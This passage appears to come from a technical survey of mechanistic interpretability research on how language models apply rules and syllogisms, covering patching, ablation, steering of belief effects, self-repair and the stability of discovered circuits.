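This swap worked almost every time in models trained on varied data, but it could fail in other models that solved the task equally well. In one experiment, every token appeared in only one role during training, either A or B. These models reached nearly perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, but the swap almost never worked. The models had probably learned which tokens belonged to which role instead of the pattern.

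The swap also worked every time in a network with no attention. A successful swap therefore shows that a model represents the rule separately from the tokens, but not that it applies the rule with the attention heads found in Llama.

The order of training can also change the circuit. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Four solved examples in the prompt show which rule applies. To make a corrupted prompt, they changed the examples' answers to fit the other rule and left the final string unchanged.

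In models that saw both rules equally often throughout training, restoring the clean attention keys in the second layer recovered over 99% of the lost accuracy for either rule, while restoring the input to that layer's MLP recovered almost none. In models that mostly saw the copy-last rule at first, restoring the keys recovered 81% for copy-first but only 39% for copy-last, while restoring the MLP's input recovered 55% and 89%, respectively. The results behind these averages differ widely between training runs. The comparison also includes all 100 models that mostly saw copy-last at first, but only the 22 of 100 equal-mix models that learned both rules well.

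### Tracing a rule learned in training

Bruijns and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on short profiles of people. Some profiles followed a set of rules, such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder", and others broke them. The researchers then trained the models further on profiles that broke no rules.

The clean prompt is "This person is named Bob and works as a". The prompt contains the condition but not the rule, so the researchers can change only the name, for instance to Alice, to whom the rule doesn't apply. They then copy the output of one attention layer at the last token from the Bob run into the Alice run and check whether "builder" becomes more likely.

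Patching the first layer greatly increased the probability of the rule's conclusion, and patching later layers had smaller effects. The first layer mattered more in models whose share of rule-breaking profiles started low and rose during training than in models whose share stayed constant. Blocking first-layer attention from the last token to the name made the models break the rules more often. Neither intervention made the models' sentences less grammatical.

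This patch doesn't locate the rule itself, because the patched output might already contain "builder", or it might contain only "Bob", with later parts of the model supplying the job. A rule about one name is also hard to distinguish from a memorised fact that Bob is a builder. Researchers can make this distinction with a more general rule by testing it on facts that the model has never seen combined.

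### Separating stored facts from a learned rule

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers to combine two facts. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". The actual experiment used 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities.

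The models saw every individual fact in training, but saw combinations of only 95% of the facts. The researchers then tested them on new combinations of facts from the 95% and on combinations of the remaining 5%. Because the models knew all the individual facts, a failure on either test meant they couldn't combine them.

The models learned their training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then they had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations from the 95%. After roughly 50 times as much training, they scored almost perfectly on these combinations, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On combinations of the other 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

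The researchers replaced one word in prompts such as "Barack, wife, born in", added noise to single activations, and counted how often the top-ranked answer changed. They call this causal tracing.

After grokking, the lower layers found the connecting entity, Michelle, and stored it at the word "wife" in layer 5. The upper layers then looked up Michelle's year of birth. Before grokking, Michelle was already easy to read from this activation, but changing the activation had little effect on the answer.

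This also explains the failure on the remaining 5%. The lower layers contain all the facts, but the model can use a fact in the second step only if the upper layers also store a copy. Training doesn't lead the model to store a fact there unless the fact appears as the second part of a combination. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that models must be trained on particular kinds of combination before they can generalise to the second step.

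High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model combines facts this way. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, which should let the second step use the same stored facts as the first. One model performed well on the reserved facts after extra training on combinations that used them in the second step, but they did not find the connecting entity in its middle layers. They converted intermediate activations directly into token scores, which could have missed an entity stored in another form. Patching would test more directly whether the model used a connecting entity.

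He and colleagues also taught new facts to models that had already learned to combine the old ones. The models could often use a new fact straight away in the first step, but not in the second, even when they had found the right connecting entity.

### What changes when the model writes the connecting fact

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers either to answer directly or to write intermediate results first. As in the earlier study, the models learned all the individual facts and were tested on entities that had never appeared in a combination. These are the shares of correct final answers.

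| Task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combine two facts | 0% | 100% |
| Sort three entities by a stored value | 18% | 92% |
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

Written steps probably help a model combine facts because it can look up the written entity in its lower layers, where every fact is stored, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts in its higher layers.

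The last task shows the opposite problem. In the version with 1% accuracy, the model correctly listed the entities that met each condition but couldn't pick out the one on both lists. It had retrieved the facts but hadn't learned a general rule for using them.

The researchers also added noise to single activations and measured how much the log probability of the right answer fell. When the models answered directly, comparison and sorting depended mainly on activations in layers 1 to 7. When the models wrote out their steps, no single token clearly mattered for these two tasks. For combining two facts, however, the written steps showed a clear sequence of dependencies in the middle and upper layers.

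In comparison and sorting, the answer may depend on several written values at once, so changing one activation may not affect it. The lack of a clear pattern in these tasks therefore doesn't mean that the models didn't use their written steps.

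## Do results from letter puzzles hold for meaningful sentences?

Letters suit these experiments because each is a single token and a model has no prior beliefs about them. Models do have prior beliefs about what ordinary sentences describe. If the prompt states that all people are blond, for example, the model has to reason from a rule that conflicts with those beliefs. Letter puzzles can't show whether the same heads still apply the rule in such cases.

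### A syllogism in letters

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, compared letters and words directly. They used syllogisms, which link two terms through a third. In this example, the right continuation is C:

`All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are`

Logicians call both opening statements premises, but each works like a rule, since "All A are B" means that anything that is A is also B. B, the middle term, appears in both statements but never in the conclusion. The researchers measured the logit of C minus the logit of B in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters and gave C the higher logit in 67% of these prompts. They chose this model because performance rose sharply between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

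The first edit, middle-term corruption, replaces the second B with a new letter, giving "All A are B. All D are C." The two statements no longer connect, so C doesn't follow, and B becomes the right continuation because it repeats the first statement. Patching clean activations into this prompt shows which components depend on the connection. Copying can't easily explain a positive score, because the clean prompt contains an extra B, and a head that copied it would favour B, the wrong answer for the clean prompt.

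All-term corruption changes every letter but keeps the form, as in "All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all D are". The researchers still compare C with B, though neither appears in this prompt, so any preference between them after a patch must come from letters that the patched activation carries. Since both prompts have the same form, this edit can't reveal components that respond only to the form.

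### How the model gets from B to C

The middle-term patches pointed to head 10 in layer 11. At the token C, this head attends more to the second B than to any other token, with an average weight of 0.15 (± 0.07). Path patching showed that it depends on four induction heads in layers 5 to 7. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. These four act at the second B, so they can detect that B has appeared before.

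To see what head 10 writes, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token scores. For each of the 26 capital letters, the head lowered the score of the letter it attended to, so it seems to write something like "not B" at the position of C.

The all-term patches showed how the letters reach the final token. Some heads in layers 9 to 12 attend to the first B and make the model favour B. They match "A are" in the conclusion to "A are" in the first statement, then copy the letter that follows it there. From about layer 14, other heads copy information from the position of C, where support for B has already fallen, and the model's preference shifts to C.

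Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction. The model first tends to repeat "All A are B", and later heads suppress that answer. An expert applying a rule of inference would instead link A to C through B, without first having to reject B.

Suppressing the repeated term is a shortcut that works in this task because the middle term is never the answer to a syllogism. But it would also favour C in "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where C doesn't follow. The tests used only valid forms, so they don't show whether the circuit can distinguish a valid argument from an invalid one with the same repeated letter.

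### Fifteen forms of syllogism

The researchers tested the whole circuit by ablating attention heads, which means replacing their outputs with averages. They call a circuit necessary if performance falls when they ablate its heads, and sufficient if it restores performance when they ablate all the other heads. These tests are separate from the patching scores of the same names. The circuit passed both tests on the original letter prompts, and also when numbers replaced the letters or "Each ... is" replaced "All ... are".

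They then tested the circuit on all 15 syllogism forms that are valid whether or not the terms refer to anything. It was necessary for ten forms and sufficient for five. Those five are the only forms without "no" or "not", and they include all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%. The circuit therefore covers affirmative syllogisms much better than negative ones.

Accuracy also depended on the order of the terms, as the table shows. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks C above B, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

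| Order of terms in the two statements | Accuracy on each form |
|---|---|
| B–A, then B–C | 84%, 68%, 53%, 22% |
| B–A, then C–B | 68%, 53%, 24% |
| A–B, then B–C | 67%, 59%, 43%, 18% |
| A–B, then C–B | 24%, 9%, 8%, 4% |

The low scores in the last row fit the error-correction account. The first statement biases the model towards B, but C comes before the second B, so no head at C's position can detect the repetition. The comparison is only suggestive, because the forms also differ in their use of "all", "some" and "no".

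### Replacing the letters with words

The word prompts came in two sets of 90. In the first, the statements are true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." In the second, at least one is false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Every term is a single token, so the prompts are the same length as the letter prompts.

Ablating the letter circuit lowered performance on both the true and the false statements, so the model still depends on those heads when the terms have meanings. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance on the true statements. On the false ones, performance rose as the researchers added the circuit's heads back but never recovered fully. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads outside the circuit, which carry beliefs from training, contribute to this gap. The true set has 70 different middle terms and the false set only 35, so the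 difference in results may not be due to truth alone.

A further test changed only the subject, A, which shouldn't affect the choice between C and B because the same reasoning works for any A. The average drop in the logit difference was 0.00 (± 0.64) with letters and 0.66 (± 1.27) with words.

If those spreads are standard deviations across prompts, changing the word raised the logit difference in a sizeable minority of them. The letter result is also an average. Individual letters shifted the model's preference, but the shifts cancelled out. The test shows that the model uses the subject's meaning, or at least its associations with the other words, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible. Changing the subject can also make a true statement false.

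*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar division in a different task, where models learn from examples which label goes with which category. A circuit found with arbitrary labels also worked for natural categories such as topic or language, provided the labels stayed arbitrary. When the labels were meaningful words, the model relied more on components outside the circuit. Removing all MLPs except a few late ones in the circuit reduced performance by 3.8 nats (units of natural log probability) with meaningful labels and by 1.1 nats with symbols.

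### Other models

Kim and colleagues repeated the letter experiments on other models and measured accuracy with both letters and words.

| Model | Letters | True statements | False statements | Suppression of the middle term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | Similar to GPT-2 Medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | Similar to GPT-2 Medium |
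| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% | Similar to GPT-2 Medium |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% | At the final token instead of at C |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% | At the final token instead of at C |

Pythia-1B's internal activity resembles GPT-2 Medium's, but it usually gives the wrong letter, so similar activity doesn't guarantee similar performance. Pythia-410M shows that a model can be highly accurate with letters without being highly accurate with words. The two larger Pythia models did slightly better on false statements than on true ones, but each set had 90 prompts, so differences of about 11 points could be due to chance.

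The other sizes of GPT-2 showed similar suppression, but in larger models more heads contributed in complicated ways. GPT-2 XL did worse than GPT-2 Large on letters but better on words, which may mean that world knowledge has more influence in larger models. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium on argumentative texts hardly changed the patterns, so the circuit probably forms during the initial training.

### Disabling letter-puzzle heads on other benchmarks

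Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer differently. They had found that disabling the top heads nearly eliminated correct steps in their letter puzzles, so they disabled the same heads on two logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter.

In ProntoQA, the model uses rules such as "Every numpus is a tumpus" to decide whether a statement is true or false. ProofWriter uses everyday words in generated facts and rules, and has a third possible answer, "uncertain". Guessing would score about 50% on ProntoQA and 33% on ProofWriter. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers, with the share of outputs in the required format in brackets.

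| Model and benchmark | Rule selection disabled | Premise selection disabled | Condition matching disabled | All three disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ProntoQA | 0.4% (100%) | 36.6% (100%) | 23.0% (100%) | 0.0% (100%) |
| Qwen3-4B, ProntoQA | 27.8% (94%) | 48.6% (96%) | 43.8% (98%) | 0.0% (3%) |
| Qwen3-8B, ProntoQA | 10.6% (98%) | 37.0% (100%) | 45.0% (98%) | 0.4% (16%) |
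| phi-4, ProntoQA | 26.2% (100%) | 28.6% (100%) | 67.4% (100%) | 35.0% (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ProofWriter | 33.2% (100%) | 51.5% (97%) | 38.7% (100%) | 33.3% (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B, ProofWriter | 35.5% (43%) | 57.7% (74%) | 47.7% (17%) | 33.3% (1%) |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 41.2% (46%) | 52.3% (59%) | 46.3% (74%) | 34.2% (44%) |
| phi-4, ProofWriter | 47.5% (93%) | 55.8% (96%) | 65.2% (100%) | 41.0% (100%) |

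As a control, the researchers disabled a random 3% of heads, which did much less damage on average across three draws. The heads under study therefore matter for more than single letters, including for invented words that a tokenizer may split into several pieces.

With all three groups of heads disabled, Llama scored zero on ProntoQA because it kept writing steps until it reached the length limit and never gave an answer. The two Qwen3 models often failed to keep the output format, so their scores in the last column are weak evidence about reasoning. The clearest evidence from these two models comes from ProntoQA with only the rule-selection heads disabled, where accuracy was low but at least 94% of outputs kept the format.

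With all three groups disabled, Phi-4 can still follow the format while its reasoning fails. In one ProntoQA problem, the prompt stated that Rex is a jompus and asked whether Rex is large. The model cited "Each numpus is fruity" to conclude that Rex is a numpus, and later derived facts about categories that the prompt never mentioned. Each time it assigned Rex a category, it still added that category to its list of known facts. It ended by judging a different statement from the one in the question.

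However, these results don't show how prior beliefs affect the models' reasoning. ProntoQA uses invented words such as "numpus" and "tumpus", so it avoids prior beliefs just as letters do. ProofWriter uses familiar words, but its facts describe made-up situations that general knowledge can't settle. The researchers also wrote the reasoning steps in the same symbolic format as in the letter puzzles, which may have made the models more likely to use the same heads.

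MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, tests whether the heads are specific to deduction. Disabling any one of the three groups hurt performance about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling all three hurt it substantially more, though the loss was still small compared with those on the logic benchmarks. The heads therefore contribute to deduction but are not exclusive to it. Some may process capital letters, which MMLU uses to label its answer options.

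### How beliefs affect judgements of validity

People tend to accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable and to reject a good one if it isn't. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models for this effect and found it in 12. The best models did less than 2 percentage points better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, but the gap reached 46.9 points in weaker models. The test started from only 40 syllogisms, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that small samples may not separate a real belief effect from noise.

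Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of this conflation inside models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One of their valid arguments with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats." Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 60.9% of those with a false one. It rejected 98.0% of invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true ones. The two gaps average 35 points. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the average fell to 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 21 points to 1 in Qwen3-14B.

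The researchers took the average activation at the last token when a model answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid". The difference gave them a direction for validity, and they found a direction for truth in the same way. In late layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction could reverse a model's judgement of validity, and the validity direction could reverse its judgement of truth.

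The two directions also had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two other yes-or-no judgements were much less similar to the validity direction, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the overlap. Part of the overlap could still come from the closely related answer words, "valid" and "true", since the researchers took the activations just before the answer.

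Models with more similar directions tended to show stronger belief effects. But when models wrote out their reasoning, the belief effect shrank without a significant change in similarity, so similarity can't fully explain the effect.

### Reducing belief effects by steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, without retraining it. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activations on the truth task from those on the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations in one layer. This cut the belief effect in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 35 points to 7, though accuracy barely rose, from 81.6% to 82.2%. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21 points to 4 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure may be a copying error, because it matches the accuracy the paper gives for written reasoning.

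In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built their vector by subtracting activations that led to wrong answers from those that led to right ones. They added it at the last token of the prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the network. The table shows results for prompts without solved examples, using the best strength they tried for each model.

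| Model | Accuracy before and after | Belief effect before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% → 74.1% | 32.4 → 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.7% → 77.8% | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.3%, no gain | 7.1, no gain |
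| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

Their measure of the belief effect is broader than Bertolazzi and colleagues' because it includes the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called every argument valid would get a high score even if the content did not affect its answers. Some of the improvement may come from correcting a tendency to call arguments valid.

For the two models that didn't respond, the researchers chose the direction of the push for each argument, because one direction made the models more accurate on valid arguments and the other on invalid ones. Their method, K-CAST, finds the stored activations from labelled arguments that are closest to the model's own, predicts whether the argument is valid by a majority vote of their labels, and pushes accordingly. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut its belief effect from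 17.5 to 4.0. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy didn't change, though its belief effect fell slightly.

Llama's gain shows that its activations contain information about validity that it doesn't fully use in its answers. But K-CAST also pushes the model towards a separate classifier's prediction, so the gain doesn't show that the model itself reasons better.

It is less clear how steering compares with written reasoning. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), written reasoning did worse than steering in every comparison, by 12% to 64%, while fine-tuning performed about as well as steering. Bertolazzi and colleagues, however, found a large benefit from written reasoning. The difference may depend on the models and prompts.

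The benefits transferred poorly to other tasks. Valentino and colleagues tested three of the steered models on ProntoQA without recalculating the steering vectors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% in Qwen2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B. All three steered scores are close to what guessing would produce. Steering also made Gemma somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, especially in Chinese, while the other two models changed less. The experiments included no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

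Rulebreakers is a benchmark where a conclusion can follow formally and still clash with the facts. Gemma's accuracy on it fell from 92.0% to 85.6%, Llama's fell slightly and Qwen's stayed the same. A model needs knowledge of the world to do well on this task, so a vector that makes it ignore content can lower its accuracy.

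## When does a patching result mislead?

An intervention can change a model's answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it, and a component can matter even when patching it changes nothing. Some misleading results come from preparation and measurement. Filters remove the puzzles on which an edit had no effect, damaging the model can raise a logit difference, and Zhang and Wang showed that errors in gradient estimates come mainly from the layers after the patched component. Other misleading results come from how the model's parts work together and from what the intervention puts into the model.

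### Heads that depend on each other or replace each other

Heimersheim and Nanda used two imaginary circuits to show that denoising one head at a time misses heads that the model needs together, and that noising one head at a time misses heads that can replace each other.

Components that work in sequence often depend on each other. In the imaginary model that predicts "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring its clean activation makes the earlier components unnecessary. Noising identifies the neuron, the head and both words. Heads that work in parallel, including backup heads, are more likely to substitute for each other.

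Even patching in both directions can miss heads that matter. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever at least two of three heads are clean. Denoising one head doesn't restore the correct answer, because the other two are still corrupted, and noising one doesn't break it, because the other two are still clean. Each head then has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1, the same scores as a head that does nothing. Patching the heads in pairs would reveal their effect.

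Most reading heads in the letter puzzles had weak scores, though those that read the premise already written in the brackets did better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because many heads carry overlapping information, so patching a few does not restore the answer, and other heads compensate when a few are removed.

Simple backup explains the weak necessity but not the low sufficiency, because if each head were enough on its own, denoising any one of them would restore the answer. The two results together fit the two-out-of-three pattern better, or a model in which dozens of heads each contribute a little. They also fit the possibility that later heads copy the changed letter directly from the residual stream, bypassing the patched heads. Patching larger and larger sets of reading heads could help distinguish these explanations. The score should jump at some point if a minimum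 number of heads is needed, rise steadily if each head adds a little, and level off early if the letter bypasses them.

### Self-repair

Backup heads also respond to the intervention itself. In GPT-2 small, when researchers ablate the heads that copy the correct name in the task with Mary and John, other heads start to copy it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this compensation the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.6. The head would still be visible, but it would seem less than a third as important as it is. Path patching from the head straight to the output avoids this by holding the other heads fixed.

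Rushing and Nanda (2024) later attributed part of the compensation to the step that rescales the residual stream, rather than to another head. Removing a large contribution can shrink the total, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

Models can also recover from damage to the prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted prompts without changing the right answer, such as by misspelling words or replacing numbers in a sequence. They then patched clean activations into the corrupted run, one position at a time. In the first layer of a 10-layer model trained on number sequences, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the intact positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final token. Pretrained models showed a similar shift,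 at depths that varied with the task.

Disabling heads in one layer of the small model, even all eight, hardly reduced its accuracy. But this result is an average over the layers tested, so a single layer could still matter.

Garg and Beck distinguish this recovery from compensation for disabled heads. It also shouldn't occur in a matched pair of rule puzzles, where the edit changes the right answer and leaves the model nothing to repair, unless the edit is incomplete. If a program changed "O is true" but left O in the running list of known facts, the model could take the fact from the list, and the measured effect of the edit would be too small.

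### Zeros, averages and activations from another prompt

Suppose one number in a head's output is 9 when A is true and 11 when C is true, and averages 10 over many prompts. Setting it to zero removes the difference between the two facts, but it also removes a constant of about 10 that later layers may depend on for every prompt. Replacing it with the average removes only the difference. Patching replaces 9 with 11, which is the value the head outputs when C is true.

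Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching in activations from another prompt because these tend to keep the model closer to its normal states. They consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. But an average can also be unnatural. In the example, the average is 10, which the head never outputs. Patching from another prompt can also produce an unusual state, because it combines parts of two runs that never occur together.

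Ablation also detects components that do the same thing on both prompts, which patching misses, so the greater damage from ablation is not always an error.

The results on rules and patterns rest on different replacements:

| Replacement | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nguyen and colleagues' tests with disabled heads on letter puzzles, ProntoQA, ProofWriter and MMLU; Wessel's removal of heads after adding a function vector; Dura and colleagues' fall in arithmetic accuracy |
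| Average | Kim and colleagues' tests of the syllogism circuit; Chen and colleagues' removal of heads by type |
| Value from another prompt | Nguyen and colleagues' sufficiency and necessity scores; Hong and colleagues' circuit tests; Wessel's copying between prompts with many and few examples |

The evidence for where the letter-puzzle heads are therefore doesn't depend on zeroing, but the near-total failure after disabling them does. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may have caused part of the damage by pushing activations outside their normal range. They also zeroed the same number of random heads in each layer, which did much less harm on the letter puzzles, so zeroing just any heads in those layers doesn't explain the failure. The selected heads might still have larger constant outputs than the random ones, which would make zeroing them more disruptive. Repeating the test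 with average outputs instead of zeros would show how much this matters.

Wessel's experiment includes a partial check. Zeroing nine retrieval heads lowered accuracy on the ABB pattern, but zeroing seven induction heads did not, so zeroing several heads does not by itself prevent the model from answering.

### Patching one direction

Some studies patch a single direction in an activation instead of a whole component. If v is a vector of length 1 and p is the size of an activation along v, the patch is:

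`patched = original + (p from donor − p in original) · v`

The donor is the run that supplies the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

`hidden = (x, 0, x)`

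`output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third`

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0. Only the third varies with the input and affects the output.

An input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and a donor input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction midway between the first and second numbers gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the donor's answer, even though the third number hasn't changed. The difference in the first number has made the second number 2, though it is 0 for every input to this network.

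Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. They swapped the order of the names in the opening clause and trained a direction to carry the names' positions from one prompt to the other. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original logit difference. Values above 100% mean that the patched model prefers the repeated name on average.

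| What they patched | Reduction | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in an MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

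Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer, which casts doubt on the apparent importance of the MLP direction. The residual stream direction passes both comparisons. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because they have more hidden dimensions than outputs. This one has 3,072 hidden numbers but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers could find an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

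In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They apply the test to the third hidden number in the small network, which everyone agrees determines the output. After they remove the part of that direction that the output ignores, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct direction.

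That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the misleading patch along the first and second numbers. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network because the output is a single number and only one direction affects it. GPT-2's MLP has many directions that affect its output, so the objection is weaker there.

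In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also point out that only 4.2% of answers flipped, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. They interpret the low share as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that one component rarely flips an answer alone, but that three components with effects this large would together flip it. The whole-MLP comparison is better evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view, because it doesn't depend on how one splits the direction.

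Patching a head's whole output avoids this problem within the head, because the head produced the copied vector itself. A similar problem can arise between heads. If two heads carry the same information with opposite effects, patching one changes the answer even though the two together make no difference. Patching both heads, or the residual stream after them, would reveal the cancellation. Steering and function vectors are more likely to mislead, because they add directions at strengths that may never occur in a normal run.

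### Does locating a fact show where to change it?

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to develop a method that changes a stored fact by editing the weights of one MLP. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. The method can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

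To explain this, Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to changing the MLP's activations along one direction. They scored each change by dividing the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest possible rise, so a rise from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, every score fell below 0.001. The edits therefore seem to work by activating a normally inactive direction, and the researchers expect many MLPs to contain one. Successfully changing a fact by editing a layer is thus only weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

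When the prompt supplies a fact such as "A is true", there is no stored fact to edit, but researchers can still insert a vector that changes the answer. Such a result can also mislead. For example, Wessel's function vector worked well only at many times its original strength.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches to written steps are less open to this objection. They insert activations that the model produces for another name, at normal strength, and the effect disappears by layer 20, so patching doesn't work at every location. But finding the heads that apply a rule doesn't show that changing them would improve the model's reasoning. Disabling heads shows only how to make the model worse, though Nguyen and colleagues hope their results will help with targeted interventions.

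### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that may change with the data. They searched repeatedly for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, mostly with gradient estimates. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten connections that share eight would score 8 / 12 = 0.67.

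Resampling the same prompts gave an average overlap of 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80, but that average covers only two of the three tasks, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

The method's settings mattered even more. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. Two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections, each of which gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Some circuits for the task with Mary and John overlapped just as little, but they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable.

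Some of the variation in a connection's score across prompts comes from the model. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the connection's average score. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the average.

Better estimates can reduce the second problem. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) moved the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. They weighted the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved, whereas the earlier method weighted all steps equally. Circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with the earlier method, and often more.

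Differences in wording could still make a result misleading. In GPT-2 small, sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so an average over both could describe a circuit that the model never uses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They are less worried about a circuit's very bad scores on individual prompts, which tend to occur when the model's own preference changes little and calculating the score involves dividing by a small number.

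Rankings of whole heads from exact patches may be more stable than lists of connections from gradients, but their stability depends on the model. Wessel ranked heads on prompts with one, two, four and ten examples. In Gemma 2-2B, four of the top five induction heads stayed in the top five for every number of examples, but only one did in Qwen3-4B.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Researchers who already have a score for every head on every prompt pair could run a similar check on their head rankings without any new patching.

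### Controls for a convincing study

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or disable random heads | Any set of that size has the same effect | The chosen heads may differ only in their layer |
| Use random heads from the same layers | The effect comes from the layers, not the particular heads | The heads may serve many other tasks |
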